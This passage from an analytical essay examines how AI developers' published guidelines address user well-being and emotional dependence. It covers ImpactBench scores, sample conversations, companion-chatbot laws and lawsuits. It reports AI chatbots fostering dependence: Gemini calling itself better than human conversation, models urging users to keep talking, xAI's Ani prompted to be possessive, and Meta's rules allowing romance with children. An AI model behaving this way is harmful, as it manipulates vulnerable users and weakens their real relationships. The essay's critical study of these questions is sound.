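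In August 2026 Google turned Gemini on by default in the classroom software of many schools that had already given pupils access to it. Google told the New York Times that pupils could now ask Gemini about their teachers' course materials and assignments. That is a possible benefit of the change, but it doesn't address the institute's findings on mental health.

### ImpactBench

The most detailed scores for recent models come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026), which tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. It used 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench. On 460 of the criteria, a model passes if it does something beneficial, such as encouraging the user to see other people, and on the other 349 it passes if it avoids something harmful, such as excessive flattery.

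For each criterion, a language model wrote three situations, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns and pressed the tested model to fail. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read each conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched Luna's in 83.3% of cases.

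Claude Sonnet 5 and Luna were also among the ten models tested, and Luna had the second-highest score. Kran and colleagues found signs in DarkBench that a Gemini judge was lenient toward other Gemini models, so some favouritism is possible here too. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter, but any influence this had on the results did not help Google much.

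On average, the models showed the beneficial behaviour in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did especially badly on emotional dependence. They avoided inviting the user to keep talking or come back in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations, and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%. The users in these conversations were pushing for such replies, so the figures are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

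In one conversation, the simulated user complained that their sister had responded to their stress at work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first explained how its replies differed from human understanding. Under pressure, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation", though it also admitted that it had no human empathy. A rule that only required Gemini to disclose that it is an AI would not have covered its claim to be better than a human conversation.

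### Wording and scores compared

A model's ImpactBench score is the percentage of conversations it passed. These scores can be compared with the three levels of wording, which range from no mention of the user's well-being to active promotion of it. Grok's known prompts are at the lowest level, though its latest model cards reach the middle one.

| Model | Company's wording | Beneficial behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harmful behaviour avoided, social criteria only |
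|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | Highest | 75.1 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Highest | 74.9 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Highest | 73.0 | 63.6 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Highest | 71.5 | 59.8 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | Middle | 68.5 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Lowest | 70.5 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic avoided harm in 64.5% of conversations on average, compared with 57.1% for the two from Google and xAI. Almost all of this 7.4-point gap is due to Gemini, so it is weak evidence that fuller wording in a developer's guidelines helps. Grok scored 64.3%, close to the average for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and higher than both Claude models. Gemini scored more than 14 points below Grok, even though Google publishes a list of harms.

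The ranking also depends on the measure and the method of averaging. Grok and Gemini both do worse than the other four on beneficial behaviour and on social harms, which include encouraging isolation. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, Claude Sonnet 5 moved slightly ahead of Grok on avoiding harm.

Even if the two companies with thin wording had come last in every column, the result could have been chance. If wording made no difference and the order were random, those two of the four companies would come last one time in six. With a fifth company that also has thin wording, such as Meta, the three would take the last three places one time in ten. Researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they treat a pattern as more than chance. Testing more models from the same companies adds little, because those models share staff, data and training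 methods.

ImpactBench did not test a Meta model. The scores for Meta here are for Llama models that predate the company's principles for Muse Spark, so they can't show whether those principles helped.

Even a clear pattern would not show that the guidelines' wording caused the scores. A company with a large safety staff may write longer documents and also train its models more carefully. Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line, and a larger Gemini model might have scored differently. A model's bad behaviour can also lead its developer to write more rules. Google, for example, published its fullest account of how Gemini should treat vulnerable people after the Gavalas family sued.

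The researchers also tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, without the system prompts used in the chat apps. Grok's sparse prompts therefore had no direct effect on its score, which mostly reflects its training. This may partly explain why Grok did so much better than in Common Sense Media's assessment, which covered the whole app nine months earlier. By the time of the later test, xAI had also begun to report tests on mental health. The two results differ in model, method and date, so comparing them can't show how much Grok improved.

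A more informative experiment would be to train two copies of one model, with a passage on the user's long-term good in the training material for only one of them. Any consistent difference in how they treated users would be due to the passage. A developer could do this with its own model, and outsiders could use one that anyone can download.

### What the tests count as good for users

The people who design these tests also have views about what is good for users. Kran and colleagues cite research suggesting that humanlike chatbots can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but in DarkBench they still penalise a model for presenting itself as a person. Building Humane Technology's first principle is to respect users' attention as a finite resource. Its founder, Erika Anderson, told TechCrunch that she saw the addictive cycle of social media and smartphones growing stronger with AI. One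 of the HumaneBench criteria in ImpactBench rewards a model for suggesting a break or a limit on the conversation.

Suppose a housebound woman spends three hours happily discussing old films with a chatbot and has nothing she would rather do. Neither a hedonist nor a desire theorist would see a reason for the chatbot to suggest a break, so a test that rewards the suggestion conflicts with both views in her case. The same suggestion could help a job applicant who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning, because he needs the sleep.

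Experts also disagreed about such criteria. On four criteria from HumaneBench, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time. Some asked why "real-world" friendship should exclude friends a person talks to online. Others wanted a clearer line between productive and harmful long use, or questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always bad.

Common Sense Media takes a stricter position for teenagers, recommending that nobody under 18 use a chatbot for companionship or emotional support. A chatbot that provided such support well would still worry its testers. The recommendation is easier to defend for a 13-year-old than for an adult, but it involves a judgement about what is good for teenagers as well as measurement.

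Overall, ImpactBench is closest to an objective list theory of well-being. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues draw on self-determination theory and on a model of flourishing that includes health, purpose, close relationships and financial stability. They also give considerable weight to independent judgement. In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a secure job and a better one that meant moving away from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra set out the considerations, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers describe this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. Under a desire theory that takes requests at face value, the model would have failed if it had refused to answer.

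The researchers publish their criteria and conversations, let outsiders propose new criteria, and decline to name a single best model. They also acknowledge that when a model passes a test of support for independence, this doesn't show that its users become more independent.

The values built into the tests also weaken the comparison between wording and scores. ImpactBench rewards much of what Anthropic and OpenAI ask for in their documents, such as leaving decisions to the user and avoiding unhealthy reliance. A company that trained its model only to do what users ask would lose points even if the training worked. If fuller wording did go with higher scores, part of the reason would be that Anthropic and OpenAI agree with the test designers about what is good for people.

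Google's models do much better when users are the judges. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a study based on users' choices between models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 97% probability of ranking first for overall preference. VentureBeat reports that Gemini 3 later came first in a blind test of 26,000 users run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. These models were older than the one in ImpactBench, so the results don't conflict. Scoring by users' choices isn't neutral either, because it treats revealed preferences as the standard. In the first study, users called ties much more often on trust, ethics and safety than on task performance, which suggests that people find it hard to tell from a short trial which chatbot treats them better.

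## What explains the missing wording

The table below compares the documents of Google, Meta and xAI with the six recommendations that Gabriel and colleagues made to developers in 2024. "Absent" means that a company could have met the recommendation in a public document but did not. "Unknown" means that the answer depends on internal work the company has not disclosed.

| Recommendation | Google | Meta | xAI |
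|---|---|---|---|
| Involve experts and different groups of users in design | Partly met: clinical experts helped to design the crisis panel | Unknown | Unknown |
| State a conception of well-being and adapt it to context | Absent | Partly met: the 2026 principles mention well-being but do not define it | Absent |
| Choose suitable proxies for well-being | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ask for users' goals and feedback, and separate immediate wishes from long-term and ideal preferences | Partly met: Google collects feedback but does not separate the two | Partly met: the 2026 principles refer to informed preferences | Absent |
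| Collect data on well-being effectively and ethically | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Monitor effects on users after release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No company fully meets any recommendation, but 11 of the 18 entries are "unknown", so the table mostly shows how little outsiders can see. Published test results don't supply the missing information. For example, xAI tested Grok 4.20 for malicious use, loss of control and dangerous abilities such as harmful manipulation, but those tests couldn't show whether people who talk to Grok for a year end up better or worse off.

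Meta and xAI also had no particular reason to follow the recommendations in a competitor's research paper. Google had more reason, since its own staff wrote them. Yet Meta has come closer than Google to stating a conception of well-being.

### A man who would rather talk to the chatbot

Suppose a divorced man of 50 finds his friends tiring and asks a chatbot to talk to him every evening so that he can stop going out to see them. He knows it is software, and he is neither suicidal nor deluded.

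Under Google's rules, Gemini should agree. The request breaks none of the policy guidelines, following directions is Gemini's top priority, and Google does not want it to judge a user's point of view. Google tells users that "Gemini is what you make it". In Google's statement on mental health, Jones Bell and Richardson warn that Gemini cannot replace therapy or crisis support for people who need them, but this man needs neither. Google has not published instructions on whether Gemini should ask about his friends, either tonight or after six months of such evenings. If he were 15, Gemini would have to avoid acting like a companion.

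Meta's leaked standards also allowed a chatbot to agree, and to turn the evenings into a romance. They gave no instruction about which acceptable answer was best for him. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes tests in which Meta's characters routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the user firmly rebuffed them.

Meta's 2026 principles give the model more guidance, but they conflict in this case. Following instructions means starting the conversation, while care for the man's well-being, and for what he would want if he were well informed, might mean asking whether he will miss his friends in a year. Meta leaves the balance to the model or to unpublished instructions for the particular product.

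Under Grok's main prompt, in the copy that pre63 posted as *Safety Instructions*, Grok would agree without lecturing the man. Grok must also answer factual questions truthfully, so if he asked whether people who drop their friends tend to regret it, he should get an honest answer. xAI does not tell Grok to raise the subject if he doesn't ask.

If he chose Ani, xAI's romantic companion, he would get a quite different response. *xAI Ani System Prompt*, a copy of the character's prompt posted by baoyu, describes Ani as the user's girlfriend in a codependent relationship. She is extremely jealous and possessive, and expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The copy is unofficial, though 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed Ani's prompt. A character that followed it would presumably object if he said he might see his friends on Friday. Many adults could enjoy this as melodrama,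 but for him the act competes with real people. In Ani's case, xAI did give an instruction that affects his friendships, but it is a bad one.

A better rule could be simple. Gabriel and colleagues end their chapter by suggesting that much of the benefit of assistants may come from helping people strengthen their bonds with others. On that view, if a user finds seeing friends tiring, the chatbot could talk to him tonight and also ask what tires him. Perhaps the trouble is the noisy pub, and a walk with one friend would suit him. Asking is hardly paternalistic, since he could ignore the question.

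### The wrong document, or an unpublished one

The wording may be missing because a list of forbidden outputs is the wrong place for a view of the good life. If so, we would expect a company with such a view to express it elsewhere.

This explanation fits Google's policy guidelines well, since they are a list of that kind, but not the approach page that Google published on the same day. That page describes what it means to serve users well and could easily have included a sentence about their long-term interests. The passage on Grok's values in xAI's February 2026 prompt was also a natural place for such a sentence.

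Meta's case is harder to judge. Its standards only separated acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and well-being later appeared in a different kind of document, the 2026 principles. But Meta had changed its whole method of writing rules by then, so the principles may reflect a new view rather than one it already held.

Another possibility is that the companies keep fuller rules private. OpenAI acknowledges that even its long Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. If the other companies also have unpublished rules, internal documents that become public should contain positive wording about the user's good.

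Two sets of internal documents have come to light, and neither supports this explanation much. Reporters quoted no such wording from Meta's standards, and Horwitz found nothing in them that barred a chatbot from claiming to be a real person. xAI's exposed instructions for Ani protected users less than its published prompts did.

Google, however, has rules against emotional dependence in minors that its two pages on Gemini's behaviour omit. In April 2026 Jones Bell and Richardson described these rules as "existing" protections, so Google had them before that description. It could have other rules that the pages omit, including some for adults.

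Leaks and company announcements are both biased samples of internal rules. Leaks make the news when they embarrass a company, and companies tend to announce the rules that make them look good. A representative sample might look better than Meta's leak and worse than Google's announcement.

### Legal caution

When a company promises to protect lonely adults, lawyers for those adults can quote the promise in a lawsuit against it. If companies omit the wording because they fear this, they would say less on the subject in public than in private, and even less after being sued.

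Five weeks after the Gavalas family sued, Google published its fullest statement on vulnerable users. A Google spokesman said the announcement was unrelated to the suit, according to the Miami Herald's *Gemini AI bot in South Florida suicide will be 'updated,' Google says*. Even if that is true, the pending case did not stop Google from publishing. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "shameless" and self-serving, so it evidently didn't calm the people suing.

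Caution seems to have affected the phrasing more than the decision to publish. Google describes its protections for minors as "designed to prevent" companionship and "intended to prevent" dependence. In both phrases, Google states an aim without promising a result. Its help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* also warns people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or other professional advice, and says they should not treat the model's answers as Google's views.

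Anthropic and OpenAI show that a company can protect itself in this way and still write about well-being. OpenAI presents its Model Spec as a target and states that its models do not yet fully match it. OpenAI's legal position is no safer than Google's. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that California named a 2026 law after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT.

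Legal caution could explain why Meta's leaked standards don't mention the danger of users becoming dependent, even though Meta wrote them for its own staff. Plaintiffs can obtain internal documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, so a careful lawyer might discourage staff from recording that a product makes people dependent. But legal caution would not explain why Meta wrote down permission for romantic conversations with children, which would be very damaging in court.

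### What California requires companies to write

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in 2026 and makes some of this wording compulsory. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

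The law also requires companies to state clearly that a chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors. Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000, plus legal fees and a court order against the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Once the protocol is online, an injured user can compare it with what the chatbot did.

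Whether a general assistant counts as a companion matters a great deal for Google. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis of the bill, written before the final version, defined a companion chatbot as a system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, excluding customer-service bots. The divorced man's Gemini could well qualify under that definition, which depended on what the system could do, not on its maker's purpose. EdTech Law Center explains that the family suing Google over a 13-year-old girl's conversations has brought a claim under the law, so a court may have to decide the question.

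SB 243 encourages companies to write about crises and children. The Future of Privacy Forum groups the duties under disclosure, safety protocols and safeguards for minors, and an operator could fulfil all of them without taking any position on how lonely adults use its chatbot. The extra duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Google's published rules follow a similar pattern, with detailed rules on crises, strict rules on children and almost nothing on dependent adults. The law may not have caused this pattern, because Google's rules on self-harm date from 2024, before the law passed.

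The knowledge requirement gave companies a reason not to find out how old their users were. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, changes that. Operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The bills Newsom signed that day also included limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

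Adam's Law could therefore affect adults by accident. A company that didn't want to check ages would have to treat the divorced man as if he were 15. Some adults would benefit and others would resent it, and the company would not have formed an opinion about what is good for either.

OpenAI negotiated over the law, which Forlini thinks could set a national standard. As more of this wording becomes compulsory, readers can infer less from it about a company's own view. China's rules on emotional dependence likewise limit what readers can infer from Chinese developers' documents.

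### The attorneys general

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over sexual material and propositions that children received on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 his office filed the company's internal emails and messages about its chatbots. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes them.

The messages show that some Meta staff had raised users' welfare. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic characters under 18 for adults was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers. In March 2024 another employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed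 hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. He pointed out that even the selected documents show that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters.

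Suits like this can make public rules more attractive, because a company can show them to a judge and to other states. Meta's agreement with 51 attorneys general in August 2026 led to a public statement of this kind about teenagers. But suits can also make it riskier for employees to write candidly to each other, since any email may end up in a filing. If employees respond by discussing users' welfare only by phone, the written record will contain less about it, even though they care as much as before.

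Lawsuits can also lead a company to change its products without changing its rules. The week before the report on the filing, Meta said it was removing teenagers' access to AI characters until it built a new version. A reader who compared only the wording of Meta's standards would have missed this change.

### Revenue from use

Companies may also avoid the subject because their income depends on how much people use their products. If so, the guidelines should lack rules that would reduce use, especially for products built for companionship.

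The evidence for a commercial motive is strongest at Meta. Current and former employees who worked on its chatbots told Horwitz that the policies reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement. Alison Lee, formerly of Meta's Responsible AI division, connected this to social media's older business of selling people's time to advertisers. She thought the best way to keep people using a chatbot was to exploit their desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". Ani's instructions and the Grok app's rewards for daily streaks suggest a similar motive at xAI.

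For subscription products, the link between use and income is weaker. Jonathan Gavalas was paying $250 a month for Gemini, according to his father's lawsuit. Unless the plan charges for extra use, each additional hour of conversation adds to the company's computing costs but not its income. But the company gains if a user feels unable to cancel, so it has some reason to tolerate attachment even when it has no reason to prolong conversations.

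OpenAI and Anthropic also earn money from people using their products, and both have written against encouraging too much use. OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A commercial motive alone therefore does not stop a company from addressing the subject. It may still explain why companies have not addressed AI companions for adults, since a rule there would cost them the most money.

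### Opposition to paternalism

Some developers may have left out well-being on principle. Mark Zuckerberg comes closest to a published defence of this position. He told Patel in 2025 that people "know what's valuable in their lives", and that being too prescriptive early on often destroys value. He said that in his experience, when a designer thinks a user's habit is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right and the designer has not yet understood why.

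This is a reasonable warning against snobbery. Earlier generations worried about novels and television, and people who had never met a friend online used to doubt that anyone could. Patel replied that TikTok's users might not say they were happy with the time they spent on it. This is a good objection because it is consistent with Zuckerberg's standard of leaving the judgement to users, but relies on their opinions instead of the hours they spend.

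OpenAI makes a different argument, about power. It values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and in March 2026 it warned against training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. It wrote that this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification from the user. OpenAI also doubts that intelligence alone could settle these moral questions, because people disagree about what counts as helpful and safe.

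The worry about power applies to well-being too, because a mistaken theory of well-being in a popular chatbot could harm far more people than one doctor's could. One response to this danger is Gabriel's proposal to rely on principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

These are good reasons not to choose between hedonism, desire theory and objective lists, but they don't justify writing nothing. Hardly any theory of well-being would support a chatbot making a man feel guilty for seeing his friends. It is bad for him under hedonism because it makes him miserable, under desire theory because he didn't ask for it, and under objective lists because it damages his friendships. A company could forbid it without choosing between these theories.

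OpenAI also gives a reason for explicit rules that counts against omitting guidance in order to stay neutral. If a company told its model only to be helpful and safe, people outside the company would have no wording to debate, and the company would leave all the difficult decisions to the model. The divorced man's chatbot will give him some answer even if its developer never considered cases like his.

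If the companies leave out this wording because they respect adults' choices, they should also avoid steering adults towards more use. Google's written rules mostly avoid doing so, though Google wants Gemini to be warm and fun. Meta and xAI steer adults towards more use in their companion products. Thongbue Wongbandue never asked Meta's chatbot for a romance, and xAI told its companion Ani to be possessive, which does not respect users' choices.

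The New Mexico filing also raises doubts about how sincerely Meta held the principle. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg believed that the "narrative should be framed around" choice and non-censorship, and that Meta should be less restrictive than its staff had proposed. The word "narrative" suggests a concern with presentation, but he may also have believed in the principle, and he made much the same case to Patel a year later.

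### Researchers and product teams

Google's researchers may have worked out what the company should write about well-being without anyone telling the people responsible for Gemini. If so, Google would have careful research papers on the subject, but its product rules would not reflect them.

That matches Google's record fairly well. But the product team must have known about the research, because the approach page links to the paper by name. If there was a divide, it was that the product team treated the paper's recommendations to developers as someone else's responsibility.

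Google may have adopted some of the advice late, in its rule that Gemini should not express needs to minors. But its clinicians could have come up with that rule themselves, since therapists have long had to think about clients who become too attached.

According to the filing, Meta's safety staff made their case directly and senior managers overruled them. The company had also dissolved its Responsible AI unit in late 2023, shortly after Lee resigned. A separation between teams therefore explains little at Meta. There is also no known evidence that xAI had a similar body of research that its product staff could have ignored.

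OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve each version. This reduces the problem, because a researcher there who worried about dependence would at least have known which document to try to change.

### When silence is evidence

A missing clause is evidence of a company's view only if the company would probably have included the clause had it held a different view.

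Silence about dependence in adults is stronger evidence of indifference in a long public rulebook than in a contract with business customers. Some invented percentages illustrate the difference, for a reader who starts out thinking it equally likely that a company does or does not care about such dependence. If 80% of companies that care would mention it in a rulebook, and 20% of companies that don't care would too, silence is four times as likely from a company that doesn't care (80% against 20%). The reader should then raise the probability of indifference from 50% to 80%. If 5% of companies that care would mention it in a contract, and 1% of the others would, silence is almost as likely from a company that cares (95% against 99%), and the probability rises only to about 51%.

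An omission is more telling when a related rule covers only part of the subject. Google's rule against emotional dependence applies only to minors. Google had clearly considered the subject, so the lack of a rule for adults looks like a decision, though it may have been made for legal reasons.

Another explanation is a clause that rules out any policy not listed. xAI told Grok not to enforce any content policies beyond those given, which in effect tells it to do nothing about anything the list omits. Meta's standards took a similar approach. They permitted the false claim about healing crystals because no policy required accuracy, and by the same reasoning they allowed anything Meta had not forbidden.

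The third is a known warning. By 2024, Google's researchers had published one and Meta's safety staff had sent one by email, so neither company can easily claim that nobody had thought of the problem by then.

Missing wording is much weaker evidence when the published text is incomplete or out of date. Willison noticed that a harmful line was missing from xAI's published prompts, so a protective line could be missing too. Training may also produce protective behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify. In recent tests, Grok avoided harmful behaviour about as often as models from OpenAI and Anthropic, despite having the least detailed known wording.

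Even strong evidence that a company has no rule is not evidence that it approves of what the rule would prevent. Its guidelines may omit user dependence because its managers think dependence is harmless, or because they think it is harmful but not the company's responsibility. The managers may also never have discussed it, or may have argued about it at length without agreeing on the wording.

### When wording is empty

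Explicit wording can be just as uninformative. Stone said in August 2025 that Meta's policies already prohibited sexual role play between adults and minors. But until Reuters asked about it earlier that month, the document Meta's contractors used to train the chatbots allowed romantic conversations with children. Before then, anyone who read only the policy would have overestimated the protection it gave, because Meta's training instructions undercut it.

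Wording also commits a company to little when nobody can tell whether the company has kept to it. OpenAI's promise about time on site depends on the word "non-beneficial". If the divorced man talks to ChatGPT for three hours a night and says he enjoys it, OpenAI could count all three hours as beneficial or none of them. Meta's commitment to care for everyone's well-being is even vaguer, because Meta does not define the term.

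Tests make such promises more meaningful. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, which outsiders can use to see where its models fall short. The set was designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. However, passing a test about one conversation is little evidence of how a model affects someone who uses it regularly for a year.

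Narrow rules are often better evidence than broad ones because they are easier to check. Google's rule that Gemini should not use language that "expresses needs" with minors is modest, but a rater can apply it to a single message. If Gemini tells a child it would be lonely without them, the rater can mark the message as a failure. Google could extend the rule to adults by adding one sentence.
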